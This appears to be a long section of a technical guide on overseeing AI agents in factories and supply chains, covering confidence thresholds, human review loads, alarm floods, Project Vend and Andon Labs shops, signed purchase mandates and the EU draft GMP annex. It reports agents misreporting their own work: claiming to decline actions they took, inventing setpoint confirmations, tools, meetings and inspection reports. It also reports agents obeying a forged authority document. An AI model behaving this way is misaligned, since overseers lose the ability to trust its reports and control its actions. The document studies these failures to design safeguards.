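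In a few cases the agent acted and then told the user it had declined. A supervisor who read only the message would believe nothing had changed.

From one generation to the next, the Claude and Gemini models improved at abstaining, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting but worse at abstaining.

Giving agents a way to ask does not solve the problem either. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed essential facts from programming and database tasks and gave agents a tool for requesting them. With all the facts, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When it had to work out what to ask, it solved 39%. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86% to 5%, mainly because it rarely asked. Another language model stood in for the human and answered only questions about the missing facts.

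Agents also differ in how sure they must be before they act. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be, then let them act on it or hand the decision to a human. The tasks included approving loans and predicting hotel cancellations, a form of demand forecasting. Qwen3.5-9B tended to act once the likely accuracy passed about 56%, while GPT-5-nano's threshold was about 91%, and neither threshold was based on how serious a mistake would be.

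The researchers then told the models that a mistake was four times as bad as a question, which means a model should ask when its chance of being right is below 75%. This alone barely changed Qwen's decisions, but when it also reasoned step by step, it chose correctly in 79% of cases. Further training on worked examples raised that to 100%, though it fell to about 84% when the researchers withheld the accuracy estimate, because the model made one up. A tool gateway can do this arithmetic without any training, but it needs a reliable probability, which is harder to obtain.

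### Confidence on live equipment

There is little evidence from real plants. In *Narrow and Deep* (2026), language-model agents adjusted temperature and humidity setpoints on an industrial equipment system, with a safety layer that checked every command. The agents brought the controlled value into its target range in 12 of 14 runs. In one run, an agent kept requesting further changes after it had reached the cumulative limit, and the run ended after five refusals in a row.

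The agents' reports were much less reliable than their control of the plant. Depending on the run, 24 to 68% of one model's factual claims had no support in the data it had just read, compared with 4 to 19% of the other's. For more than three hours of one temperature run, the agent issued no commands but reported five setpoint changes, four of them with invented confirmation values. When it detected that the setpoint had not moved, it attributed the problem to the plant. Any confidence it stated during those hours would have been based on actions it had not taken.

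Confidence in a diagnosis is also different from confidence in a remedy. *OperAItor* (2026), which studies language-model agents that help chemical plants recover from faults, warns that an agent may identify a fault correctly and still recommend a step that hastens a shutdown. If a gateway compares a confidence score with a threshold, that score should therefore measure confidence in the proposed action.

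### Should high confidence earn more permission?

A cautious plant could use confidence only to restrict the agent. If G is the set of actions the gateway allows and A(p) is the set the agent may take at confidence p, the rule is

A(p) ⊆ G for every p

When the agent's confidence is low, a permitted request goes to the supervisor, but no level of confidence allows the agent to exceed a limit. In the invented paint oven example, an agent that is 99.9% sure still cannot move the setpoint more than 5 °C from the last approved value. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for fault recovery, in which a separate program checks every proposal before it reaches the equipment, however sure the model is.

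The main argument for this rule is that it limits the damage from a bad confidence score. If the score is worthless, the agent asks some needless questions, but all the plant's fixed limits still apply. If high confidence could lift those limits, a bad score would remove them just when the agent was confidently wrong. An agent trained to finish tasks would also learn to report high confidence if that unlocked more tools, and an attacker could manipulate the score to unlock them.

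The objection is that this throws away useful information. After Hathidara trained a small model on the final outcomes of its tasks, the tenth of steps it was most confident about came from successful attempts about 4.3 times as often as the average step did. In live simulated tasks, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained model was better at recognising tasks it would fail than at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task, but recognising those tasks would still help a plant decide which jobs to give it.

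Some questions also have no independent check. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) gives KnowNo as an example, since no fixed rule can establish which bowl the user meant. In such cases, reliability estimates are the best available basis for deciding whether to ask a person. KnowNo lets a high score replace a person's answer, but it never gives the robot a new skill, so it is compatible with a fixed outer limit.

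A plant can calculate the cost behind this objection. Suppose the oven agent hits its 5-degree cap ten times a day and would be right in 99.8% of those cases. Asking every time costs 1,000 euros a day. If each mistake costs 20,000 euros, acting alone would cost 10 × 0.002 × 20,000 = 400 euros a day on average, so the cap wastes 600 euros a day.

But the plant first has to show that the 99.8% is accurate, which takes about 1,500 requests without a mistake, or five months at ten a day. The supervisor's answers to those requests provide the evidence. If the record is good enough, the engineers can raise the cap to 7 °C for that type of batch, and the agent saves the money without its live confidence score changing any limit. They would have to restore the old cap whenever the paint, the thermometer or the model changed, because the 1,500 results came from the old combination.

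## When the alarm reaches a person: the Milford Haven refinery, 1994

Sending a doubtful decision to a person helps only if that person has the time and information to judge it. Plant operators have long had this problem with alarms. An explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 led to official British guidance on it.

### Five hours of alarms

Staff at the refinery faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the accident, according to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*. The regulator's case summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists several failures. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. The control-panel graphics gave no proper overview of the process, and the number of alarms in the emergency made the operators' response less effective. The plant had also been modified without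 an assessment of the possible consequences. Staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

Correct alarms can be confusing when a valve is shut but shown as open. Liquid collects upstream and sets off level and pressure alarms there, but an operator who believes the valve is open will look for another cause. A screen comparing the flow into and out of each vessel would show where the liquid was collecting, but someone reading alarms one at a time has to work that out from memory.

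A false reading kept the alarms silent at Buncefield, whereas the operators at Milford Haven had both a false indication and more alarms than they could use.

### How many alarms one person can handle

According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, the accident led HSE to look at alarms more critically. In 2000, HSE advised companies to find out whether they had an alarm problem, fix any problem they found, and check the results. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) had published its guide to alarm systems, Publication 191, in 1999. The guide's fourth edition, *Alarm Systems*, came out in 2024. The American standard ISA-18.2 and the international standard IEC 62682 cover the same subject.

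The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) combines the targets from all three documents. The targets apply to large plants with a central control room.

| Measure, for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
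| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Split between low, medium and high priority | About 80%, 15% and 5% | Far from this split |

An alarm flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The target of keeping floods to 1% of the time still allows about seven hours of flood a month.

The steady rate of one alarm in ten minutes reflects how long an operator needs to assess the problem, correct it and see the reading recover. The limit of ten during an upset has some experimental support. Reising and Montgomery (2005), in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, describe an earlier study that used video of operators in realistic simulators and found that they took about 49 seconds on average to respond to an alarm. If operators should be busy no more than 80% of the time, each alarm takes up 49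 / 0.8 ≈ 61 seconds, which allows about ten in ten minutes.

Many plants did not meet these targets. Reising and Montgomery collected data from 37 consoles at refineries and petrochemical plants in the early 2000s. About a third averaged less than one alarm in ten minutes. Only two came close to the limit for upsets, and those two may not have had a serious upset during the study. At 24 consoles, more than 100 alarms arrived in at least one ten-minute period, a rate at which EEMUA expects operators to give up on the alarm system. Typical performance was probably worse, since companies tended to submit data from their better consoles.

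Besides a tolerable alarm rate, HSE requires every alarm to have a defined response and to give the operator enough time to carry it out before the situation gets worse. An agent message such as "confidence 71%, please review" doesn't meet these requirements, because it leaves out what the supervisor should check and how long the process can wait.

### One hundred reviews a day

Suppose an agent makes 2,000 decisions a day and escalates 5% of them. At six minutes each, those 100 reviews take ten hours, which is more than one person can do in an eight-hour shift. If 20 decisions are bad and 16 of those are escalated, 84 of the 100 reviews will find nothing wrong, and the other four bad decisions will go ahead without review.

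The table shows what might happen if the plant moved the threshold. The 5% row is the case above. The other rows are invented to show a typical pattern, in which the first reviews find the most errors.

| Share escalated | Reviews a day | Hours of work | Bad decisions reviewed | Sound decisions reviewed | Bad decisions not reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40 | 4 | 11 | 29 | 9 |
| 5% | 100 | 10 | 16 | 84 | 4 |
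| 10% | 200 | 20 | 18 | 182 | 2 |
| 20% | 400 | 40 | 19 | 381 | 1 |

Going from 5% to 10% takes ten more hours a day and sends two more bad decisions to the reviewer, while going from 10% to 20% takes another twenty hours a day and sends one more bad decision.

The reviewer may also approve a bad decision. Suppose the reviewer spots three-quarters of the bad decisions at 100 reviews a day but only half at 200. The plant then stops 12 bad decisions at the lower workload and 9 at the higher one, so doubling the reviews lets three more through. The cost rule for thresholds assumes a fixed cost per question, but each extra question can also leave less attention for the others.

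This plant needs a separate reviewer, because these reviews would take up 25 minutes of every hour for the operator who already handles the alarms. The number of interruptions would still be just under the 12 alarms an hour that the magazine Chemical Engineering gives as the most an operator can manage over the long term. A console that meets the target of one alarm every ten minutes produces 144 alarms a day. Adding 100 reviews a day, or about one every 14 minutes, would bring the total to about ten interruptions an hour.

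Escalations also tend to arrive together. If a thermometer fails or a new solvent is introduced, the agent may start escalating every decision. At 2,000 decisions a day, that means about 14 requests every ten minutes, which would count as a flood if they were alarms. Those 14 requests would add 83 minutes of work to the queue. The gateway should therefore group requests that have the same cause. If more than five arrive in ten minutes, for instance, it could suspend the agent's write access and send the supervisor a single message about the failed thermometer.

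Difficult work can produce a similar load even without a fault. The stricter software in the Harbin experiment handed over a quarter of its episodes. At that rate, this plant would have 500 reviews a day.

### Do reviewers notice the bad requests?

Some of the most detailed recent figures come from programmers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By default, it used to ask the user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic writes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, the company changed the default on several of its plans so that a classifier, a program that sorts commands into acceptable and dangerous ones, reviews them in the user's place.

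Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. That rate alone is little evidence of careless review, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97 out of 100 commands if 97 were safe. Anthropic accepts that most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands.

The company's test with dangerous commands is more informative. Hyrax reports that human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate did not change.

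Fatigue could explain why the share of dangerous commands the testers caught fell from 17% to 5%, but they missed about 83% even early on. Breaks and shorter shifts would therefore have solved only a small part of the problem. The testers may not have recognised the danger, or may not have expected any. If the reviewer in the worked example did as badly, they would work ten hours a day and stop about two of the 16 bad decisions sent for review, so 18 of the original 20 would go ahead.

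Hyrax concludes that the problem affects engineers everywhere who face repeated approvals that feel low-stakes, but one test on computer commands can't support so broad a claim. A supervisor who has run an oven for ten years may spot a wrong temperature more easily than a programmer spots a dangerous command. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since auto mode lets its agent work longer without interruption. And the classifier still let 116 dangerous commands through.

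The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them. Some probably did so because they wanted something else, not because the plan was dangerous, but the figure suggests that people read plans. A plant could therefore ask the supervisor to approve the oven's temperature plan for a whole shift, including its limits, instead of 50 separate changes.

British guidance on alarms can be used to judge how much protection a reviewer provides. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* covers alarms that a site counts as protection against a major accident. The protection includes the sensor, the alarm, the operator's response and the equipment the operator uses to act. If the company claims that together these reduce the risk by a factor of more than ten, HSE treats them as a safety instrumented system, which must meet stricter standards. A tenfold reduction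 means the protection fails no more than once in every ten times it is needed. A reviewer who misses 86.4% of dangerous requests reduces the number that get through by a factor of only 1 / 0.864, or about 1.16.

HSE's guidance does not cover what reliability to assume for an operator, so a plant that relies on reviews should measure how reliable its reviewers are. The engineers could mix two known bad requests into the queue each day and set the gateway to refuse them whatever the supervisor answers. After a month they would have about 60 results. If the supervisor had approved 15 of the bad requests, he or she would have caught 75% of them.

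### Losing practice

People also tend to rely on an automated system instead of checking for themselves, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. CISA warns that operators may miss critical safety information if the AI misses it. In the worked example, nobody looks at the four bad decisions below the threshold, and a supervisor who assumes that the agent reports every problem has little reason to search for them.

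CISA gives no measurements of this or of how fast manual skills fade, but the learned controller at ENEOS Materials shows how much practice operators can lose. Before it took over, they adjusted two valves by hand about 96 times a day, and anyone who joined later may never have done so. Reviewing an agent's decisions keeps people somewhat in practice, but they mainly see unusual cases and miss the routine ones that teach them how the process normally behaves. Running the valves by hand for one eight-hour shift a month would give the operator on duty about 32 adjustments. If that is too risky on the live plant, operators could practice on a simulator instead.

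A person also needs time to understand the process again. The 49 seconds per alarm came from operators who were already at their screens during an exercise. A supervisor who has not looked at the agent's work for three hours has missed about 250 decisions, and first has to find out which batches are running and what the agent has changed. The engineers could measure how long this takes with unannounced drills, in which they hand the process to the supervisor and time how long the supervisor takes to correctly describe its state and choose the next step.

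### A handover for the paint oven

When the paint-oven agent asks for 189 °C and the 5-degree cap blocks the request, a workable handover could look like this:

| Part of the handover | What the engineers set |
|---|---|
| Recipient | The shift supervisor on duty, by name; after 11 minutes, also the maintenance engineer on call |
| Evidence | The exact change, the rule that stopped it, both thermometer readings with their validity checks, heater power, and the last three hours of temperatures and changes |
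| Possible answers | Approve this change once, refuse it, or stop the agent |
| Time limit | 22 minutes |
| If nobody answers | The gateway refuses the change, the oven stays at its last approved temperature, and the agent cannot write until a person restores its access |
| Authority to stop | Any operator may stop the agent or the oven without asking a manager |

The time limit allows each person five minutes to reach a screen and six to review the request. The engineers then have to check that the oven can safely go that long without a decision. An unanswered request must never count as approved, because the busiest supervisor would then approve the most requests simply by not getting to them.

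The evidence has to include information that does not depend on the agent's account. If an agent at Milford Haven had asked for help, it might have reported the valve as open because the control system indicated that it was. The supervisor could have checked this against a flow reading from beyond the valve. For the oven, the supervisor can check heater power. If it keeps rising while the displayed temperature stays flat, a thermometer may be wrong. The screen could also show the readings before the agent's recommendation, so that the supervisor forms an opinion first. This makes each review slower, which is another reason to limit the number of reviews.

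Staff may have the authority to stop a unit and still hesitate because stopping costs money. The attempts to keep the Milford Haven unit running suggest that a plant should write down in advance when to stop. For the oven, the rule could be that the operator ends the batch if the two thermometers disagree and nobody can explain why within 15 minutes. Managers then have to accept that some of these stops will prove unnecessary.

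### Approving each action or stepping in

A person can watch the agent and intervene when something looks wrong, instead of approving each action. Programmers often shift towards this approach as they gain experience. In a study of Claude Code that Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, as The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports. After about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%, according to Blockchain News. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users.

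The higher interruption rate suggests that experienced users were still paying attention. It does not show that they caught more errors, because they may also have given the agent harder tasks, which would need more correction.

Supervision can work in a plant when a person can notice and correct a problem before it does harm. If the supervisor checks the oven every 30 minutes, the agent can raise the setpoint by the full 5 °C that its cap allows between checks. The engineers must therefore make sure that every batch can tolerate an extra 5 °C for half an hour, plus the time it takes the supervisor to understand the problem and the oven to cool. If a delicate paint can't, they should lower the cap or have someone check more often.

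Approval in advance makes more sense for rare actions that nobody can undo, such as draining a tank. If there are three such requests a week, the supervisor can spend 20 minutes on each. Neither method is fast enough for actions that can do harm within seconds. Only fixed limits and automatic protection will help with those.

The two methods can also work together. If the classifier blocks three commands in a row or 20 in a session in auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. A plant's gateway could similarly refuse bad requests by itself and call the supervisor after the third refusal in a row. But it should then suspend the agent's write access, because asking the supervisor to approve every action would bring back the stream of requests that reviewers handle badly.

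## Purchasing and inventory agents in supply chains

A purchasing agent usually has time to ask a person about an order. But once a supplier has accepted the order, the buyer needs the supplier's agreement to cancel it, and returning a truckload of the wrong solvent costs money.

Suppose the factory with the paint oven lets an agent buy solvent. The gateway accepts orders only for listed products from suppliers that a person has checked. It caps each order at 2,000 euros and each week's orders at 5,000 euros. The weekly cap limits how much the agent can spend by splitting a large purchase into smaller orders. The agent cannot add a supplier, change a supplier's bank details or release a payment. A separate program pays an invoice only if it matches the order and a delivery that warehouse staff have confirmed.

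Orders above a cap go to a named buyer in the purchasing department. If the buyer doesn't answer, refusing the order is not always safe, because the factory could run out of solvent. For products the factory uses every week, the gateway could place a standard order that a person approved earlier.

### A shop in an office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how a language model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Anthropic set up the shop with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety. It consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, could search the web, keep notes, message customers and wholesalers, and change prices. Andon Labs restocked the fridge and, without telling the model, played the wholesaler.

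The agent, nicknamed Claudius, quickly found suppliers for unusual requests, such as a Dutch chocolate milk, but the shop lost money. The steepest loss came from metal cubes, which the agent bought in quantity and sold below cost. It ignored an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online. Customers talked it into discounts, and it was offering discount codes again within days of announcing an end to them. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to an account it had invented.

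Fixed rules outside the model could have prevented some of this. A gateway can reject any price below the purchase cost, and the checkout can fill in the payment account itself. Claudius's only limit on order size was an instruction not to order much more than the machine and storeroom could hold. Like Replit's code freeze, that limit worked only if the model complied.

The agent's notes were no substitute for a log either. They included a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never took place.

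### Which procedures helped

A second Anthropic report, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), covers a later phase, in which the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic switched to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. It gave the agent a customer database, better web search and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. The agent could also collect payment before ordering. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

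Anthropic counts forcing the agent to follow procedures among the most effective changes. Before quoting a price or delivery date for a new product, the agent had to check both with its research tools. Prices went up and waits got longer, but the quotes became more realistic. The size of this effect is unclear, because the models and tools also changed and customers had begun to tire of asking for discounts. The procedure was also still an instruction to the model. The agent's inability to pay was a firmer control, because it had to ask a person before each purchase.

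A second agent, acting as chief executive, was meant to impose financial discipline. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But the chief executive approved about eight of every nine requests for lenient treatment, refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic notes that the two agents shared many blind spots because they ran on the same underlying model. A factory that separates ordering from payment should therefore not rely on a second copy of the purchasing agent to approve payments. A program that compares the order, the delivery and the invoice is much harder to manipulate.

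Wall Street Journal reporters tested how easily someone could take over the approver's authority. They gave the shop's agent an official-looking document, probably written by AI, in which the board suspended the chief executive's power to approve decisions. According to a passage of the article quoted on Hacker News, the chief executive accepted this after some discussion, and everything in the shop became free. The document would have had no effect on a gateway that accepts changes of authority only from an administrator's account.

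Spending caps would not have prevented another mistake. An employee asked for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price set in advance, and the chief executive drafted terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The onions would have cost only $260, far below any sensible cap for a factory. To block such deals, the gateway could accept only one kind of contract, with a fixed quantity, price and delivery date, and send any other terms to a person.

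### What the human purchasing step stopped

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines at AI companies and related firms. The machines had made more than $14,000 in sales, but no agent had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in.

In the most serious attempted fraud, customers set up Slack profiles identical to an Andon Labs employee's. The messaging software showed the agent only names, so it could not tell the profiles apart, and it agreed to resell MacBooks for $5 each. Nobody bought the laptops, because a person had to complete every purchase. Giving the agent a unique account number for each user would have let it tell them apart, but the human check worked even though nobody had foreseen this trick.

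That step didn't cover what the agent promised to customers. During a "happy hour", one agent sold $50 of store credit for $1. A customer then bought $50,000 of credit for $1,000, which Andon Labs counts as a direct loss of $49,000. The agent spent nothing, so a cap on purchases would not have applied. An industrial agent could cause a similar loss by promising a customer a fixed price or accepting a penalty for late delivery. It needs a cap on the total value of its promises as well as on its spending.

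The report also shows why investigators need a record of actual tool calls. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 claimed to have a tool that filled an Amazon shopping cart for a person to approve. When a staff member questioned this, the agent gave the tool a name and listed its inputs, but the tool did not exist. Andon Labs uses other language models to check short stretches of the agents' messages for misbehaviour, but concedes that these models often lack the context to tell whether a statement is true. The gateway's log could settle whether the agent's claim was true, since it would contain no calls to such a tool.

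Another agent was asked for the latest safety inspection report on a machine and invented one, with a date and findings. If a purchasing agent invented a certificate of purity, the factory might use a chemical that nobody had tested. The certificate should go directly from the laboratory to the system that releases deliveries for use.

### A boutique and a café in 2026

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs gave an agent $100,000, a corporate credit card and two employees to manage. The rent is $7,500 a month. The shop had lost about $13,000 by the time of a Bloomberg report summarised in bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. The agent had ordered too many kinds of scented candle. It estimated that the shop needed about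 $500 a day in sales to break even.

When someone online asked for logs separating human decisions from the AI's, Andon Market's agent responded with a blog post, *On Running a Real Business*. It wrote that it had "researched and approved" several orders that week. A factory would normally separate researching orders from approving them, but this agent did both and offered only its own description as evidence.

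Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026, where an agent called Mona managed human baristas. By early May the café had sold more than $5,700 of food and drink, but less than $5,000 of its starting budget remained (Daily Sabah, *Meet Mona*, 2026). Mona ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for the tiny café (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *The barista is human*, 2026). It also bought 120 eggs, although the café had no stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, according to Andon Labs' own account (quoted in Willison, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, 2026).

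Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thinks the repeated orders probably came from the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Older orders no longer fitted, so the model chose without them. Ordinary stock software avoids this by calculating

order = target − (stock on hand + stock already on order)

If the target is 500 napkins, with 100 in the cupboard and 400 on the way, the right order is zero. An agent that stops counting the delivery orders another 400, and 400 more the next day. The gateway should supply the number of napkins on order itself and refuse any order that would take stock plus open orders above the target.

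The agent also ordered too late. It missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to place expensive emergency orders with a grocery delivery service, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. On days when it missed the bakeries' deadlines, the baristas took sandwiches off the menu, which a standing order would have prevented.

*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café was still unprofitable in November 2026. It had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many of those days running the model cost at least as much as the café's revenue.

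### How far a small shop informs a factory

These projects are good evidence that certain errors happen, but not of how often they would happen in a factory. Many of the vending machines' customers were AI company staff who tried to trick the agents for fun, often several times a day. Andon Labs set up the shops to find failures and chose to give the agents wide freedom.

A factory normally buys listed parts from known suppliers to a written specification, so a purchasing agent there has fewer chances to order something the site can't use, such as eggs for a kitchen without a stove. The agent also deals mostly with sellers instead of customers, so its readiness to give discounts may matter less. But suppliers' sales staff are professional negotiators, and an agent that tries to please whoever writes to it could accept a higher price or a longer contract.

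Industrial orders are also larger, and mistakes in them can be harder to spot. Baristas would notice a delivery of 6,000 napkins, but a warehouse worker may not notice that a drum contains a slightly different grade of solvent. The errors over identity and open orders can happen in a business of any size, so a factory should test for both before it lets an agent spend money.

### When the stock record is wrong

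A purchasing agent usually relies on a database record of how much stock is on the shelf. Like the level gauge on a fuel tank, that record is an indirect measure and can be wrong.

Suppose the paint factory uses four spray nozzles a day and reorders when the stock falls to 40. The system shows 120 nozzles, but the shelf is empty because the last delivery went to another site after someone had recorded it as received. Workers borrow nozzles from a neighbouring line instead, so nobody scans a withdrawal, the record stays at 120, and the agent never reorders.

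The agent's confidence would not reveal the problem. At the old rate, the factory would use about 56 nozzles in the next two weeks, so the agent can be more than 99% confident that 120 are enough. With each further day without withdrawals, it forecasts lower demand and becomes more confident.

Adding deliveries to the opening stock and subtracting withdrawals would not help either, because the total would include the false delivery. The check needs information from another source, such as the production record or the carrier's delivery note. If the production record shows that the factory has painted as many parts as usual, it must have worn out nozzles, yet the storeroom has no record of any leaving. The delivery note gives the other site's address.

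The system can also look for a suspicious lack of withdrawals. If withdrawals happen independently at an average rate of λ a day, the chance of seeing none in t days is

P = e^(−λt)

For the nozzles, λ is 4, so the chance of a day without withdrawals is about 1.8%, and the chance of two such days in a row is about 0.03%. After two such days, the system could ask someone to count the shelf, which takes a minute. The method is much slower for rarely used parts. If the factory uses a pump seal once a month on average, almost five months must pass without a withdrawal before the chance falls below 1%. Staff therefore need to count critical spare parts on a fixed schedule, whatever the record shows.

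The opposite error leads to overbuying. If the record shows zero when the shelf holds 120, the agent orders more, and the weekly cap limits the cost until someone notices. In both cases, a person who has looked at the shelf should correct the record, because an agent that can edit stock figures could make its own mistaken orders appear to balance.

Accurate sales records can still mislead an agent about demand, because they omit what customers wanted but could not buy. The Stockholm café stopped ordering pastries and fresh food in the summer, after the agent noticed how much the staff threw away, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026). A barista said lunchtime customers asked for food and left. The sales data did not include those lost sales, so it gave the agent no reason to start ordering again. The café could have tested the decision by stocking a few pastries one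 day a week, or by having baristas record what people asked for.

### Small changes that grow along the chain

Vending-Bench, the Andon Labs simulation that led to Project Vend, has a model run a single vending business. In a supply chain, one company's orders are the next company's demand, and sensible decisions at each stage can together produce a bad result.

Take a shop, a wholesaler and a factory, each of which keeps two weeks of stock based on the latest week's demand. Each one orders

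O = D + 2 × (D − D′)

where D is this week's demand and D′ is last week's. Suppose customers have been buying 100 units a week and now buy 110. The shop orders 110 + 2 × 10 = 130, to replace what it sold and raise its stock. The wholesaler's demand has gone from 100 to 130, so it orders 190. The factory's demand has gone from 100 to 190, so it orders material for 370. A 10% rise in sales has nearly quadrupled the order for material.

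If customers keep buying 110, the shop orders 110 the following week. The wholesaler, whose demand has dropped from 130 to 110, orders only 70. The factory then has far too much material and orders none. Supply-chain managers call this the bullwhip effect. It happens without AI, and real delivery times make it worse. Agents could speed it up if they reorder several times a day instead of once a week.

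Each company's order follows correctly from its own data, so neither a stock check nor a confidence threshold would stop it. Sharing the shop's sales figures with the wholesaler and the factory would show both that demand had risen by only ten units. A gateway could also send any order more than 30% above the recent average to a person. The shop's order of 130 would just pass, but the wholesaler's 190 and the factory's 370 would not.

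### Evidence that both companies can accept

Suppose the solvent supplier delivers 5,000 litres and the factory says its agent ordered 500. Each company has a tamper-evident log that supports its own version. The logs may conflict even if nobody has altered them, because each company decided what to write in its own.

Digital signatures solve much of this problem. The factory's order system signs each order with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The supplier keeps the signed order, and the factory keeps the supplier's signed acceptance. In a dispute, each side can produce a document that only the other side's key could have signed. If the signed order is for 500 litres, the supplier cannot change it to 5,000 without making the signature invalid. An outside witness or a SCITT service can add proof of when the document existed.

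The signature still doesn't show that a person at the factory wanted the solvent. To show that, the person has to sign something too. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, introduced in September 2025, calls such a signed permission a mandate. In the original version, one kind of mandate covers the exact items and price of a purchase that the person approves on the spot. Another lets the agent buy while the person is away, within conditions the person signed beforehand.

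For the solvent, the buyer might sign a mandate for up to 500 litres of one grade, from either of two suppliers, at no more than 2,000 euros in total, valid until Friday. The agent attaches the mandate to the order. The supplier can then refuse an order for 5,000 litres before loading a truck, because it exceeds the mandate. A forged board document or a copied Slack profile would also fail the supplier's check, because neither comes with the right person's signature.

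A genuine mandate can still allow too much. If the agent sends the same mandate for 500 litres to both suppliers, each sees a valid permission, and the factory may receive 1,000 litres. The gateway or a payment service therefore has to track how much of each mandate the agent has used. A vague mandate, such as one for "solvent for the paint line", would let the agent buy the wrong grade without exceeding its authority. A buyer who signs 100 mandates a day may also read them no more carefully than programmers read commands.

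A mandate also does not prove that the goods arrived. The factory needs a separate receipt signed by a warehouse worker who has checked the drums. That worker should not be the person who signed the mandate.

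## Medicine factories: Europe's draft AI annex and an FDA warning letter

In a medicine factory, the staff who make a batch may not release it for sale. A separate quality unit checks the record of how they made it and decides whether to release it. The rules behind this, known as good manufacturing practice (GMP), are much older than AI agents. Nobody can tell by looking at a tablet whether it contains 5 mg of a drug or 50 mg, and measuring the dose destroys the tablet, so the factory tests a sample and relies on records for the rest. If someone finds a fault after the sale, the same records show which batches to recall.

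These records are useful only if nobody can change them undetected. The US regulation on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, requires a secure, computer-generated audit trail with the date and time of every operator entry or action that creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not hide the earlier value, and the company must keep the trail at least as long as the record. The European guidance on computerised systems, Annex 11, asks companies to consider an audit trail for all GMP-relevant changes and deletions, depending on the risk. They should document the reason for each one and review the trail regularly. If a technician corrects the weight of an ingredient from 5.0 to 5.2 kg, an inspector should be able to see both figures, when the change happened and why.

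Neither rule requires hashes or an outside witness, so a company can comply with an audit trail that a determined administrator could rewrite. The rules also focus on changes to records, but an investigator needs more than that to explain an agent's decision.

According to European Pharmaceutical Review, Annex 11 last had a substantial update in 2011 and was not written with machine learning in mind. In July 2025, European regulators proposed a stricter version and a new annex on AI. The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* covered both, along with a revised chapter on documentation. That chapter would require text, images, video and audio to stay complete and readable for as long as the factory keeps them.

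### What the draft annex allows

Inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote the AI annex, *Annex 22*, with PIC/S, an international association of medicine inspectorates. The six-page document covers critical uses of AI, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

A model is acceptable for such uses only if it is both static, meaning it does not keep learning during use, and deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output. A learned controller could qualify if its parameters stayed fixed. BCOOLER, the cooling controller, probably could not, because about 5% of its actions were experiments.

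The draft still allows a factory to retrain a model between periods of use, but the factory must document any change to the model, the system or the process and decide whether to test the model again. For the chip-chemical model that worked best with an update every five batches, the factory would have to make this decision about every ten days.

Under the draft annex, generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". In non-critical applications, qualified staff must make sure that the output is suitable. The draft excludes language models by name, even though a company can make their answers more repeatable by setting them to pick the most likely next word every time.

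Drapeau (2026) points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that the word "agent" does not appear in the draft. The draft would still keep an agent out of critical uses if it is built on a language model, which makes it generative, or if it may take a different route through the same task, which makes it probabilistic.

For permitted models, the draft annex says the system should log the model's confidence score for each prediction during testing, "where applicable". The model should also have an appropriate threshold so that it makes predictions only when suitable. If confidence is very low, the factory should consider having the model report "undecided".

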